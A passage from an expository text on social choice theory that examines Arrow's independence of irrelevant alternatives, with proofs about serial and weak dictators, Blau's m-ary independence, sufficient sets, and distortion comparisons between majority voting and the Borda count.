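Man and Takayama also assume a unanimity condition. If everyone finds one member of a menu at least as good as each of the others, and at least one person strictly prefers it in each comparison, the group chooses that member alone. They prove that with at least three alternatives and every profile allowed, only serial dictatorships satisfy all three conditions. Under a serial dictatorship, the first person's favourites form a shortlist, the second person's favourites on that list form a shorter one, and so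 on, until a fixed ranking settles any remaining ties. Each independence condition alone is compatible with democracy, since both ways of using the Borda count also satisfy the unanimity condition.

*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) also distinguishes the two ideas. In its model, a planner's evaluation of the alternatives can depend on the menu. One theorem combines IIA with a separate condition that removing "comparable" alternatives from the menu leaves the evaluation of the others unchanged. An alternative is comparable if, for each individual, something in the comparison set gives the same pay-off. Another condition similarly limits IIA to comparable alternatives outside the menu, so preferences over other outside alternatives may affect the evaluation.

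### How a group's power spreads from pair to pair

The steps that extended person 1's power from A over C to A over B work for any group, and repeating them proves Arrow's theorem. A group G prevails on x over y if society ranks x above y whenever everyone in G prefers x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. G decides x over y if society ranks x above y whenever everyone in G prefers x to y, whatever the others prefer. Under IIA, one profile is enough to show that a group prevails.

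Suppose that G prevails on x over y, and let z be any third alternative. Consider a profile in which the members of G rank x above y and y above z, while everyone else ranks y above both x and z, with x and z in either order.

1. Society ranks x above y, because G prevails on that pair and IIA carries the result to this profile.
2. Society ranks y above z by the Pareto condition, because everyone prefers y to z.
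3. Society ranks x above z by transitivity.
4. By IIA, society ranks x above z at every other profile with the same individual preferences over x and z.

The argument places no restriction on the others' preferences over x and z, so G decides x over z whatever those preferences are. If there are three people and G has one member, G was at first known to get its way in only one of the 27 possible patterns of preference over x and y. G is now known to get its way in all nine patterns over x and z in which its member prefers x to z.

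A second construction extends the group's power in the other direction. Let G rank z above x and x above y, and let everyone else rank both z and y above x. Society ranks z above x by the Pareto condition and x above y by G's power, so it ranks z above y. The others may rank z and y either way, so G decides z over y. Repeating the two constructions shows that a group that prevails on one pair decides every pair in both directions. For example, the second construction extends G's power from x over z to y over z, and the first then extends it to y over x.

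It remains to reduce the group to one person. By the Pareto condition, the whole population decides every pair. Take any group that decides every pair and has at least two members, and divide it into two parts, G₁ and G₂. Consider this profile:

| Group | Ranking |
|---|---|
| G₁ | x, y, z |
| G₂ | y, z, x |
| Everyone else, if anyone remains | z, x, y |

Society ranks y above z, because all of G₁ and G₂ do. If society also ranks x above z, G₁ has prevailed on that pair, since everyone else prefers z to x. If it does not, z is at least as high as x, so by transitivity y is above x. G₂ has then prevailed on that pair, since everyone else prefers x to y. Either way, a smaller group has prevailed on one pair and so decides every pair. In a finite population, repeating this division ends with a single person, who is a dictator. This is Condorcet's profile with groups in place of individual voters.

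Man and Takayama's proof for choices follows similar steps. They start with a Condorcet profile and take the people who rank one of the chosen alternatives first. They then show that this group has power over one pair, then over all pairs, and finally over larger menus. Independence of infeasible alternatives lets them apply each result from one profile to the next.

The argument fails for the Borda count at its first step. In Maskin's first profile, the Borda count ranks x above y although only 45% of voters prefer x to y. The argument then needs a profile in which those 45% rank x, y, z in that order and the others put y on top. Maskin's second profile is of this kind, but there the Borda count ranks y above x. Without IIA, the fact that the 45% prevail in one profile does not imply that they prevail in the other.

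### Observability

Theorists have offered surprisingly few arguments for IIA, given how heavily the proof relies on it. Brian Barry and Russell Hardin wrote in 1982 that "one cannot easily intuit what it means or why it matters", and suspected that readers take it for granted for that reason. According to course slides from Stanford University's *Preference Aggregation*, Arrow wrote in 1952 that the essential argument for the principle was its direct appeal to intuition. By 1967 he considered it stricter than desirable but useful in practice, because it spares a society from gathering limitless information about options it does not have.

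In the second edition of his book, Arrow argued that judgements about welfare should rest on observable behaviour. In his view, one could ideally observe people's preferences among the alternatives available to society, but not their preferences among infeasible ones.

Hansson objected that this argument supports less than Arrow needed. It concerns only the set of feasible alternatives, whereas Condition 3 applies to every set. Suppose that x, y, z and w are all feasible. Preferences over all four are then observable, and the argument does not rule out using preferences about z to rank x and y. A society that applied the Borda count to exactly the feasible alternatives would never use an unobservable preference, but it would still violate IIA.

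In *Democracy Defended* (2003), Gerry Mackie finds an equivocation in the word "irrelevant". George W. Bush, Al Gore and Ralph Nader were all candidates in the 2000 American presidential election. It seems right that the social ranking of Gore and Bush should not depend on what voters think of Abraham Lincoln, who was not running. But IIA also excludes what they think of Nader, even though he was on the ballot, voters had to consider him, and their preferences about him were as observable as their preferences about Gore.

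These objections do not undermine Arrow's point about the cost of information. An institution that has to compare two options has a practical reason not to survey people about further options if the survey would be expensive. That reason does not apply in an election where the voters have already ranked everyone on the ballot.

### Strategic voting

Another argument for IIA is that it protects a voting method from manipulation. Blin (1976), in *How Relevant Are 'Irrelevant' Alternatives?*, considers this the strongest rationale for the condition and traces it to Condorcet's work on juries and elections. Iain McLean wrote in 2003, "Take out [I] and you have gross manipulability." Maskin makes the related argument that IIA prevents similar candidates from splitting the vote.

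Under the Borda count, a voter who prefers A to B can help A finish ahead of B by moving B to the bottom of the ballot. IIA blocks this tactic because the group's ranking of A and B cannot depend on where the voter places the other candidates. The voter can affect that ranking only by changing their stated preference between A and B.

However, IIA alone does not prevent manipulation. A rule that always adopts the reverse of person 1's ranking satisfies IIA, since the social ranking of each pair depends only on person 1's preference over that pair. But person 1 can get exactly the ranking they want by submitting its reverse. Preventing manipulation also requires that moving an alternative up a ballot never lower it in the social ranking.

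Majority voting has both properties. Suppose that x beats every other candidate when everyone votes sincerely, and that some voter prefers y to x. That voter's sincere ballot already ranks y above x, so changing it cannot make y beat x, and y cannot become the candidate who beats everyone. The voter can at most create a cycle.

Miller (2018), in *Reflections on Arrow's theorem and voting rules*, similarly argues that pairwise majority rule is both "strategyproof" and "spoilerproof", whereas real-world voting rules can be neither. He admits that pairwise majority rule is not fully specified, because it needs a supplement when majority preferences form a cycle, but he considers cycles rare in practice.

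No democratic rule has this protection on the full domain. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if at least three alternatives can win, any rule that always selects a single winner is either dictatorial or sometimes open to manipulation. Man and Takayama derive both this theorem and Arrow's from their three conditions, which explains why the two results are so similar. The case for IIA as a safeguard is therefore strongest where majority cycles are unlikely. It also applies only to voting, since an economist who judges social states by preferences that are already known has no strategic voting to prevent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, strategic behaviour played no part in Arrow's presentation of his theorem.

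### The cost of ignoring other alternatives

Arrow meant IIA to discard some information, since he wanted to exclude comparisons of utility between people, even indirect ones made through other alternatives. *Is democracy meaningless?* (Mackie 2003), a chapter of the same book, separates two parts of this exclusion. The definition of a social welfare function excludes direct measures of how strongly people feel, because the function takes only rankings as input. IIA also prevents the comparison of x and y from using the rankings of third alternatives.

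Delemazure, Lang and Pierczyński (2024), in *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives under the Lens of Pairwise Distortion*, measure the loss from this second restriction. Their first example has 102 alternatives. In it, 51% of voters rank x first, y second and then the 100 others. The remaining 49% rank y first, then the same 100 others, and x last. Majority voting puts x above y, but the first group may care little about the difference between its top two, while the second group's preference for y over x is probably strong. With last place scored as 0, the Borda count gives x an average of 51.51 points per voter and y 100.49.

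The loss can be measured by placing voters and alternatives at points in a space, where a greater distance means a worse alternative for the voter. When a rule chooses between x and y, its pairwise distortion is the voters' total distance from the alternative it picks divided by the smaller of their total distances from x and y. A distortion of 1 means that nothing is lost. The measure adds up distances across people, which is the kind of comparison that Arrow rejected, so it will persuade only those who think such sums are meaningful.

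In the worst case, majority voting has a distortion of 3. Let x and y be one unit apart. Half of the n voters are at y, and the other half are midway between the two and prefer x. The tied vote is broken in favour of x. The voters' total distance from x is n/2 + n/4 = 3n/4, and their total distance from y is n/4. The ballots do not show that half the voters have a strong preference and the other half almost none. Voters' rankings of another alternative between x and y could show this difference, but a rule that satisfies IIA cannot use them. Its distortion therefore stays the same however many alternatives there are and wherever they lie.

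Other rules can do better or worse than 3, depending on the positions of the extra alternatives. Delemazure and colleagues calculate the worst case over all positions of the voters when all voters and alternatives lie on a line. In the table, m is the number of alternatives, including x and y. Odd Borda is a variant of the Borda count with the scores …, 7, 5, 3, 1, 0, and k-approval gives one point to each of a voter's top k alternatives.

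| Rule for choosing between x and y | Most helpful positions | Most harmful positions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority (satisfies IIA) | 3 | 3 |
| Borda | (m + 1)/(m − 1) | 2m − 1 |
| Odd Borda | (2m − 1)/(2m − 3) | 4m − 5 |
| k-approval, with k from 2 to m − 2 | 2 | unlimited |
| Plurality | 3 | unlimited |

With 11 alternatives, the Borda count's worst case ranges from 1.2, when the extra nine are in the most helpful positions, to 21, when they are in the most harmful ones. It is 1.2 when they are spaced evenly between x and y, because the number of alternatives a voter ranks between x and y then roughly indicates how strongly the voter prefers one to the other.

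The higher figure comes from placing all nine next to x. Ten voters are also close to x, slightly beyond the cluster, so they rank the nine first, x tenth and y last. Each gives x only one point more than y. An eleventh voter, just past the midpoint on y's side, ranks y first and x last, which gives y ten points more than x. If the resulting tie between x and y goes to y, the group picks an alternative far from ten of its eleven members. The number of alternatives between x and y on a ballot is misleading here because the nine are almost the same option.

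A designer who can choose the extra alternatives therefore has good reason to use the Borda count, but a group that expects an opponent to choose them is better off with a rule that satisfies IIA. Delemazure and colleagues consider even spacing the more natural case, since alternatives placed uniformly at random along a line are evenly spaced in expectation.

Average losses are much smaller than these limits. In simulations with two alternatives, the average distortion was very close to 1, and its highest value, for two voters, was about 1.11. These figures also apply to majority voting with any number of alternatives. In further experiments with 30 voters and up to 15 alternatives, Delemazure and colleagues drew preferences from random utilities, from random positions in a plane and from ratings that 95 people gave to 16 bars. The Borda count had a lower average distortion than majority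 voting in all three settings, and its advantage grew with the number of alternatives. The advantage of the Copeland rule, which ranks each alternative by how many others it beats in majority contests, also grew. Plurality voting did worse than majority voting, and its average distortion rose as alternatives were added. The Borda count also did worse than majority voting when voters and alternatives were spread uniformly along a line.

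## Independence over larger sets of alternatives

The Borda count can do better than majority voting because it uses the rankings of every alternative when it compares two of them. A compromise would let the social ranking of x and y depend on a few further alternatives, but not on all of them. According to *Independence Weakening in Judgment Aggregation* (Mintz-Woo 2010), the first review of Arrow's work, by William Baumol in 1952, already suggested IIA and transitivity as candidates for weakening. On the full domain, however, the most obvious compromise is equivalent to IIA, and those that differ from IIA have to treat some alternatives differently from others.

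### Blau's m-ary independence

In 1971, Julian Blau proposed a compromise that applies independence to sets of a fixed size, which can be larger than pairs. Let k be the total number of alternatives and m a whole number from 2 to k. A rule satisfies m-ary independence if, for every set S of m alternatives, the social ranking of S is the same in any two profiles whenever each individual ranks S the same way in both profiles.

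With m = 2 this is IIA. With m = k every rule satisfies it, because two profiles that agree on all the alternatives are identical. The cases in between seem to form a scale from IIA to no condition. Blau called his article *Arrow's Theorem with Weak Independence*, although "weak independence" now usually means a different condition, under which a strict social preference may become a tie but may not reverse.

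Independence over smaller sets implies independence over larger ones, because two profiles that agree on a set also agree on all its subsets. IIA extends from pairs to larger sets for the same reason. In *Restricting the domain allows for weaker independence*, Kruger and Sanver (2018) trace this observation to a 1954 article by Kenneth May and note that the implication holds on every domain.

Blau showed that, conversely, m-ary independence implies IIA on the full domain whenever m is less than k. There are therefore only two distinct conditions, IIA and k-ary independence.

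### Sufficient sets and the intersection principle

The quickest explanation uses an idea that the economists Donald Campbell and Jerry Kelly developed later. A set Y of alternatives is sufficient for x and y if the social ranking of x and y is the same at any two profiles that agree on Y. Anyone who knows the rule and how each individual ranks the members of Y can then work out how society ranks x and y. The full set X is sufficient for every pair, and adding alternatives to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient.

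IIA requires that, for every x and y, the pair {x, y} be sufficient for x and y. M-ary independence requires that every set of m alternatives containing x and y be sufficient for them.

The intersection principle states that on the full domain, if Y and Z are both sufficient for x and y, then so is their overlap. To prove it, take two profiles that agree on the overlap. The aim is to find a third profile that agrees with the first on Y and with the second on Z. One can build it separately for each person:

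1. Write down the person's ranking of the overlap, which is the same in both profiles.
2. Insert the other members of Y where the first profile has them, either level with some member of the overlap or in a gap above, between or below its members.
3. Insert the other members of Z in the same way, following the second profile. If members of Y and Z fall into the same gap, put those from Y higher.
4. Put any alternatives that belong to neither set at the bottom.

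Each joined ranking is complete and transitive, so the rule, which has an unrestricted domain, must cover the profile made up of these joined rankings. Since Y is sufficient, society ranks x and y the same way at the first profile and the joined profile. Since Z is sufficient, society also ranks them the same way at the joined profile and the second profile. The social ranking of x and y is therefore the same at the first and second profiles, although these profiles need to agree only on the overlap of Y and Z.

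With four alternatives and m = 3, the sets {A, B, C} and {A, B, D} are both sufficient for A and B, and their overlap is {A, B}. The table applies this to the earlier example in which a voter moves B from second place to last under the Borda count.

| | Before the move | Joined profile | After the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A, B, C, D | A, D, B, C | A, C, D, B |
| Voters 2 and 3 | B, A, C, D | B, A, C, D | B, A, C, D |
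| Borda score of A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Borda score of B | 11 | 10 | 9 |

In the joined profile, voter 1 ranks A, B and C in the same order as before the move, and A, B and D in the same order as after it. Under 3-ary independence, the social ranking of A and B cannot change between the first column and the second, because everyone's ranking of A, B and C is the same in both. It also cannot change between the second and the third, because everyone's ranking of A, B and D is the same in both. It must therefore be the same before and after the move, as IIA requires. The Borda count breaks 3-ary independence at both steps, since B leads A in the first column, ties with A in the second, and falls behind A in the third.

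The general result follows in the same way. If m is less than k, then for any third alternative z there is a set of m alternatives that contains x and y but not z. All such sets are sufficient, and x and y are the only alternatives they all contain, so applying the intersection principle repeatedly shows that {x, y} is sufficient. With ten alternatives and m = 9, for example, eight sets contain x and y, and each omits a different one of the other eight alternatives. Their intersection is {x, y}, so only information about that pair is permitted.

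The condition fails as a compromise because it requires every set of a given size to be sufficient. The ranking of x and y cannot depend on preferences about z if some set without z is also sufficient. Arrow's theorem therefore still holds when (k − 1)-ary independence replaces IIA. Coban and Sanver, in *Social Choice without the Pareto Principle under Weak Independence*, cite Blau's result as their first example of the theorem's robustness to weaker versions of IIA.

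One could also require independence only over a chosen family of sets of any size. By the same reasoning, this implies IIA if, for each pair of alternatives, the sets in the family that contain the pair have no other alternative in common. *On S-independence and Hansson's external independence* (2015) gives a general characterisation of the independence conditions equivalent to Arrow's.

### When the joined profile is not available

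The proof of the intersection principle fails if the joined profile lies outside the domain. Kruger and Sanver give an example with four alternatives in which each voter must submit one of six rankings:

- B, A, C, D
- C, A, B, D
- C, D, B, A
- B, D, C, A
- A, D, B, C
- D, A, C, B

In this domain of six rankings of four alternatives, any three alternatives appear in each of their six possible orders exactly once. A voter's ranking of three alternatives therefore determines the position of the fourth, and two profiles that agree on three alternatives are identical. Every rule, including the Borda count, thus satisfies 3-ary independence on this domain.

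IIA is still restrictive there. Suppose one voter ranks A, D, B, C and another ranks B, A, C, D. A has 7 points and B has 6. If the second voter switches to B, D, C, A, then A drops to 5 points while B stays at 6, so the social ranking of A and B reverses even though neither voter has changed how they rank A against B. Connecting the second voter's two rankings through {A, B, C} and {A, B, D} would require the ranking B, D, A, C or B, C, A, D, and neither is on the list.

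Kruger and Sanver find this escape from Arrow's theorem unsatisfying because a condition that every rule meets excludes nothing. They therefore construct a second domain, with five alternatives and 14 rankings, on which 4-ary independence does exclude some rules. Seven of the rankings place A above E and B above D, while the other seven place E above A and D above B. Their rule selects the group that contains more voters' rankings, then applies pairwise majority voting to those voters alone. Majority voting produces no cycles within either group.

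Any four of the five alternatives include both A and E or both B and D, so a voter's ranking of four alternatives always shows which group it comes from. The rule therefore satisfies 4-ary independence. It also satisfies the Pareto condition and has no dictator, but by Arrow's theorem no rule on the same domain can have both of these properties and satisfy IIA. Kruger and Sanver admit that they designed the domain more or less for this purpose. The example shows that Blau's result depends on unrestricted domain, but not that the result is likely to fail in elections.

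### Independence of some alternatives

Blau's result allows some sets of a given size to be sufficient for a pair while others are not. Campbell and Kelly (2000), in *Information and Preference Aggregation*, studied a condition that permits this, called independence of some alternatives. It requires that for every pair x and y, at least one proper subset of X be sufficient, and the subset can differ between pairs. Because enlarging a sufficient set keeps it sufficient, the condition means that society can rank each pair while ignoring at least one alternative's place on the ballots.

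The Borda count fails even this test. In the table above, moving D changes the result between A and B, and so does moving C. The positions of A and B can't be ignored either, since either could be everyone's first choice or everyone's last. Campbell and Kelly (2009), in *Pareto, Anonymity or Neutrality, but Not IIA*, recall Fishburn's early doubts about rules that, like the Borda count, require preference information on all the alternatives.

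Campbell and Kelly found that relaxing IIA even slightly, while keeping transitivity and the Pareto condition, "opens a floodgate of possibilities" for rules without a dictator. Their examples include the "gateau rules", which rely on a distinguished alternative that someone must choose in advance. The following layered rule, which is not their formula, shows simply how such an alternative helps.

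Let Q be the status quo. Society ranks each alternative above Q, below Q or tied with Q, just as person 1 does. It orders the alternatives above Q by person 2's ranking and those below Q by person 3's ranking.

| | First profile | Second profile |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | A, B, Q, C | A, Q, B, C |
| Person 2 | B, C, A, Q | B, C, A, Q |
| Person 3 | C, B, Q, A | C, B, Q, A |
| Social ranking | B, A, Q, C | A, Q, C, B |

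In the first profile, A and B are both in the upper layer, so person 2's preference for B prevails. In the second, person 1 has moved B below the status quo, which puts A ahead. Nobody's ranking of A and B has changed, so the rule violates IIA. It satisfies independence of some alternatives because people's rankings of A, B and Q are enough to determine the social ranking of A and B, and C never affects the result.

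The social ranking is always transitive, since it consists of separate layers with a transitive order inside each. The Pareto condition also holds. If everyone prefers x to y, person 1 cannot have put x in a lower layer than y, and if both are in the same layer, whoever orders that layer prefers x. There is no dictator, because the social ranking in the first profile goes against person 1's preference for A over B and person 3's preference for C over B, and in the second it goes against person 2's preference for B over A.

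A person could hold any of more than 102 million weak orderings of ten alternatives. But to compare two alternatives, the layered rule needs only each person's ranking of those two and Q, which can take 13 forms.

Mintz-Woo objects that rules of this kind are difficult to defend because they need a distinguished alternative. In preference aggregation, the alternatives are supposed to start with no claim to acceptance, and the purpose is to choose one of them. Campbell and Kelly had anticipated the question of which alternative to distinguish and deliberately left it open. They suggested that the choice could depend on the context. A legislature could use the status quo, for example, and people dividing goods could use the equal division.

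Their reply is persuasive when the special position has an independent justification. Many legislatures do compare each bill with the existing law, and an equal division is a recognisable starting point for bargaining. In an election, no candidate has a similar claim to a special position. If the ranking of two candidates depended on how voters placed them relative to a third, the third would have a role that the other two lacked and that the voters had not given it.

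Layered rules also leave much of the decision to individuals. If person 1 prefers a hundred alternatives to Q, person 2 alone determines how society ranks those hundred. Campbell and Kelly (2009), in *Uniformly bounded information and social choice*, prove a similar result for any rule that meets two conditions when there are infinitely many alternatives. Suppose the rule satisfies the Pareto condition and some fixed number limits the size of the sufficient set needed for each pair. Then there are arbitrarily large finite sets of alternatives within which one person is a dictator, at least on a rich subdomain of profiles.

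Two later papers describe what a society gives up if it reduces this power. Without assuming the Pareto condition, Campbell and Kelly (2010), in *Uniformly bounded sufficient sets and quasi‐extreme social welfare functions*, find that reducing the scope of someone's dictatorial power requires an equal increase in the share of pairs that society ranks regardless of anyone's preferences. Campbell and Kelly (2013), in *Uniformly bounded sufficient sets and quasitransitive social choice*, find a similar trade-off when only strict social preference must be transitive, where less veto power means more pairs for which a strict social preference can go in only one direction.

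### Independence for a single pair

Campbell and Kelly considered a still weaker condition, which Mintz-Woo calls weakest independence. It requires only that at least one pair of alternatives have a sufficient set smaller than X. The social ranking of every other pair may depend on the whole profile.

This condition is easy to satisfy. A group could set aside one alternative, w, and rank the rest by the Borda count as if w did not exist. It could then insert w just below the lowest alternative that everyone prefers to w, or at the top if there is none. The social ranking of any two other alternatives then does not depend on how voters rank w. This method treats all voters alike and satisfies the Pareto condition, but it treats w differently from the other alternatives.

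Neutrality, or equal treatment of alternatives, makes a great difference. Here it means that if every voter relabels the alternatives in the same way, the social ranking changes by the same relabelling. For instance, if all the voters exchange A and B on their ballots, A and B exchange places in the result. Single-profile neutrality is a different condition, which compares two pairs within one profile. Campbell and Kelly studied the effect of combining neutrality with a very weak independence condition in *Social Welfare Functions that Satisfy Pareto, Anonymity, and Neutrality, but not IIA* (2006 working paper, published in a journal in 2007).

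The main result also uses weak unanimity, which requires society to rank an alternative alone in first place if everyone does. If the domain is full and there are at least three alternatives, then weakest independence, neutrality and weak unanimity together imply IIA. Mintz-Woo presents the proof in three parts.

The first part extends the condition from one pair to every pair. By weakest independence, some pair x and y has a sufficient set that leaves out at least one alternative, z. For any other pair, u and v, we can relabel the alternatives so that x becomes u, y becomes v and z becomes some alternative w. By neutrality, the relabelled rankings lead to the relabelled result, so society can rank u and v without information about w. The rule therefore satisfies independence of some alternatives.

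Next, the alternative that society ignores when ranking a pair cannot belong to that pair. Suppose the social ranking of x and y did not depend on where anyone placed x. Consider one profile in which everyone ranks x first, y second and the rest in some fixed order, and another in which everyone swaps x and y. The ballots are identical once x is removed, so the social ranking of x and y must be the same in both profiles. But weak unanimity puts x above y in the first and y above x in the second. The same argument applies to y.

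Society can rank x and y without information about some third alternative z. By neutrality, swapping the labels of z and any other third alternative shows that society can also rank x and y without information about that alternative. So for each third alternative, there is a sufficient set that omits it. By the intersection principle, the overlap of these sets, {x, y}, is also sufficient. This holds for every pair, which is IIA.

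Suppose there are four alternatives and society can rank A and B without using voters' preferences about D. By neutrality, it can also rank them without using preferences about C. The sets {A, B, C} and {A, B, D} are then each sufficient for ranking A and B, and the rest of the argument is the same as for 3-ary independence.

It follows that a neutral and weakly unanimous rule either satisfies IIA or needs to know how people rank all the alternatives in order to rank even one pair. The Borda count and plurality voting are of the second kind. By Arrow's theorem, so is every neutral rule on the full domain that satisfies the Pareto condition and has no dictator. Neutrality is hard to give up in elections, so there is little hope that a modest amount of information beyond what IIA allows would be enough for an election rule.

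Mintz-Woo argues that the prospects are better in judgement aggregation, where a group must reach consistent views on logically connected propositions. A court's view on whether a defendant is liable can reasonably depend on the judges' views about whether there was a contract and whether the defendant broke it. Propositions have different logical roles, so there is less reason to treat them alike. Under a weak form of neutrality, the implications between Campbell and Kelly's conditions no longer hold in judgement aggregation, and Mintz-Woo finds acceptable rules that satisfy the weaker independence conditions.

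### Why these conditions are interprofile

In Fishburn's terms, all the independence conditions above are interprofile. A set is sufficient for x and y if the social ranking of x and y is the same at any two profiles that agree on the set. Neutrality under relabelling also compares two profiles, one before the relabelling and one after. Of the conditions in Campbell and Kelly's theorem, only weak unanimity can be checked at each profile separately.

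The recombination test gives the same result even for the weakest condition. Let f copy person 1's ranking everywhere and let g copy person 2's. Both satisfy IIA and therefore every independence condition in this family. Choose one profile at which the two people hold opposite rankings without ties, and let h follow g there and f everywhere else. If person 2 moves any single alternative, h switches from person 2's original ranking to person 1's, which reverses the social ranking of every pair. The social ranking of each pair therefore depends on how people rank every other alternative, so h violates weakest independence, even though at each profile it gives the same ranking as f or g.

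The conditions differ in how many comparisons of profiles are needed to prove a violation. Two profiles are enough for m-ary independence, as they are for IIA. Independence of some alternatives fails only if there is a pair for which society cannot ignore any alternative, so proving a violation requires a suitable comparison of profiles for each alternative that society might ignore. Proving a violation of the weakest version requires this for every pair.

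## Weak independence: rankings may loosen but not reverse

Blau's condition and those of Campbell and Kelly change which preferences can affect the social ranking of two alternatives. Another way to weaken IIA is to limit how much that ranking can change in response to changes in preferences about other alternatives. Donald Campbell proposed a condition of this kind in 1976, and Baigent used it in *Twitching Weak Dictators* (1987) to prove a variant of Arrow's theorem.

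### The condition

Let R and R′ be the social rankings at two profiles in which every individual ranks x and y the same way. Weak independence requires that

- if x P y, then x R′ y;
- if y P x, then y R′ x.

Society may rank x above y at one profile and tie them at the other, a change Baigent called a twitch, but it cannot reverse the ranking. IIA allows no change, so it implies weak independence. If social rankings never contain ties, the two conditions are equivalent, because x R′ y then means x P′ y. Coban and Sanver call weak independence quasi IIA.

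Like IIA, weak independence is an interprofile condition. The rule h, which copied person 1 at one profile and person 2 at another, ranked A above C at the first and C above A at the second. This complete reversal violates weak independence, so weak independence also fails the recombination test.

Weak independence avoids Holliday and Pacuit's counterexample to IIA. In their example, a swap of A and C turns a profile where A is clearly ahead of B into Condorcet's profile, where all three candidates tie. Weak independence allows A's lead over B to become a tie, but IIA does not.

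The Borda count violates even weak independence, since it reverses x and y in Maskin's example. The Copeland rule violates it too, as Holliday and Kelley point out in *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (2021), and two voters are enough to show it. If one voter ranks x, z, y and the other ranks y, x, z, then x beats z and the other two pairwise contests are tied, so Copeland ranks x above y. If both voters keep their preferences between x and y but move z, so that their rankings become x, y, z and y, z, x, then y beats z, the other two contests are tied, and Copeland ranks y above x.

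Baigent offered two justifications for the weaker condition. The first is that Arrow's conditions conflict, so at least one must be weakened or dropped. The second is that IIA excludes comparisons of position, such as counting one voter's first place for more than another's second place, as well as comparisons of how strongly people feel. Baigent saw weak independence as a small step towards admitting comparisons of position. The step is very small, because information about position can only determine whether a strict preference becomes a tie.

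### Baigent's theorem and its correction

A weak dictator is a person k such that, for every profile and every pair x and y, x Pₖ y implies x R y. Society may tie x and y when k prefers x, but it never ranks y above x. Baigent's theorem states that every social welfare function that satisfies unrestricted domain, the Pareto condition and weak independence has a weak dictator.

Baigent stated the theorem for three or more alternatives. In 2000, Campbell and Kelly showed that it needs at least four.

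Majority voting gives a simple counterexample for three alternatives, if the number of voters is odd and their ballots contain no ties. Society follows the majority on every pair, except that all three alternatives tie when the majorities form a cycle. Any strict social preference then agrees with the majority, so it cannot reverse while individual preferences over the pair stay the same. No voter is a weak dictator, because the others can outvote any one person.

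This rule also satisfies the Pareto condition. Suppose everyone prefers x to y and there is a cycle. One majority must then prefer y to z, and another must prefer z to x. Everyone in the first majority ranks x, y, z, while everyone in the second ranks z, x, y. The two majorities would then have no member in common, which is impossible because any two majorities of the same electorate overlap.

With four alternatives, the rule can violate the Pareto condition:

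| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | x, y, z, w |
| 2 | z, w, x, y |
| 3 | w, x, y, z |

Everyone prefers x to y. By two votes to one, y beats z, z beats w, and w beats x. These majorities form a cycle through all four alternatives, so they all tie, and society is indifferent between x and y.

The same profile leads to a proof of the corrected theorem. Say that a group can block y against x if society never ranks y above x when everyone in the group prefers x to y. Suppose society ranks x above y at some profile where everyone in G prefers x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. By weak independence, society ranks x at least as high as y whenever people have these preferences over the pair. Now let everyone in G rank x above y and y above z, and let everyone else rank y above both x and z. Society ranks x at least as high as y, and y above z by the Pareto condition, so it ranks x above z.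 The people outside G may rank x and z in any way, so by weak independence G can block z against x. Similar steps extend this power to every pair, as in the proof of Arrow's theorem.

By the Pareto condition, the whole population can block every pair. Suppose a group with at least two members has this power. We divide it into two parts and give one part voter 1's ranking from the table, the other part voter 3's ranking, and everyone outside the group voter 2's ranking.

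1. Society ranks x above y by the Pareto condition.
2. It ranks y at least as high as z, because the whole group prefers y to z.
3. By transitivity, it ranks x above z.
4. If it ranks w above z, the part with voter 3's ranking has prevailed, since nobody else prefers w to z.
5. If it does not, z is at least as high as w, so x is above w. The part with voter 1's ranking has then prevailed, since nobody else prefers x to w.

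In either case, a smaller group has prevailed on one pair and can therefore block on every pair. Dividing the group repeatedly eventually leaves one person, who is a weak dictator.

In his original proof, Baigent tried to do this with three alternatives, using a profile in which everyone prefers x to y. The conclusion that one part of the group has gained power by itself also requires everyone outside the group to prefer y to z and z to x, but no transitive ranking contains all three preferences. The fourth alternative solves the problem by supplying a unanimous preference compatible with the rest.

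### How much power a weak dictator has

A weak dictator need not be a dictator. Suppose that society adopts person 1's ranking, except that it ties person 1's top two alternatives if everyone else prefers the second to the first. Let person 2 rank B, A, C and person 3 rank B, C, A. If person 1 ranks A, B, C, then society ties A and B above C. If person 1 instead ranks C, A, B, society adopts that ranking. The social ranking of A and B changes from a tie to A above B, although nobody changed their ranking of those two. This rule satisfies the Pareto condition, and society does not always adopt person 1's strict preferences.

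Coban and Sanver combine the corrected theorem with its converse. If there are at least four alternatives and individuals submit rankings without ties, a social welfare function that meets the Pareto condition satisfies weak independence exactly when it has a weak dictator. The converse, that a weak dictator implies weak independence, holds because the weak dictator has the same preference over x and y in any two profiles that agree on that pair. Society never strictly opposes that preference, so it cannot strictly rank x above y in one profile and y above x in the other.

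There can be only one weak dictator. Suppose there were two, one ranking z, x, y and the other x, y, z, while everyone else prefers x to y. The two disagree about x and z and about y and z, so society must tie both pairs. Transitivity would then tie x and y, even though everyone prefers x to y.

Baigent found it intriguing that weakening independence has much the same effect as weakening transitivity, which also replaces dictators with people who hold vetoes. *Collective rationality and decisiveness coherence* (Cato 2017) describes Gibbard's result for rules that satisfy IIA and the Pareto condition when only strict social preference has to be transitive. Such a rule has an oligarchy, a group that gets its way when its members agree and in which each member has a veto. The oligarchy can include everyone, as it does when society ranks one alternative above another only if all individuals do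 and otherwise ties them. Weak independence with full transitivity rules this out, because it gives the veto to one person.

Cato (2015), in *Weak Independence and Social Semi-Orders*, relaxes both requirements at once, combining weak independence with social preferences that form a semi-order, and proves that someone still has a veto if there are at least six alternatives. Social preferences form a semi-order if, for example, society prefers x to y only when x's score is higher by more than a fixed margin. A series of small differences can then add up to a strict preference.

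### Turning cycles into ties

The prospects are much better without the Pareto condition. Coban and Sanver describe all the social welfare functions that satisfy weak independence, again for individual rankings without ties. One can construct any of them in two steps:

1. Choose a rule f that compares each pair of alternatives using only individual preferences over that pair. Its comparisons may form cycles.
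2. At each profile, choose a complete and transitive ranking R that may turn f's strict preferences into ties but changes nothing else. If f places x at least as high as y, so does R.

The second step forces the members of any cycle to tie. Each is at least as high as the next in R, and the last is at least as high as the first, so transitivity makes them all equal. If everyone in Condorcet's profile ranks a fourth alternative, D, below A, B and C, majority voting produces a cycle of A, B and C, with D below all three. R must then tie A, B and C. It can place them above D or tie all four, but it cannot place D above them.

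Every rule constructed this way satisfies weak independence. If R ranks x strictly above y at a profile, so does f, since otherwise R would have to rank y at least as high as x. A reversal in R between two profiles that agree on x and y would therefore require a reversal in f, which IIA rules out.

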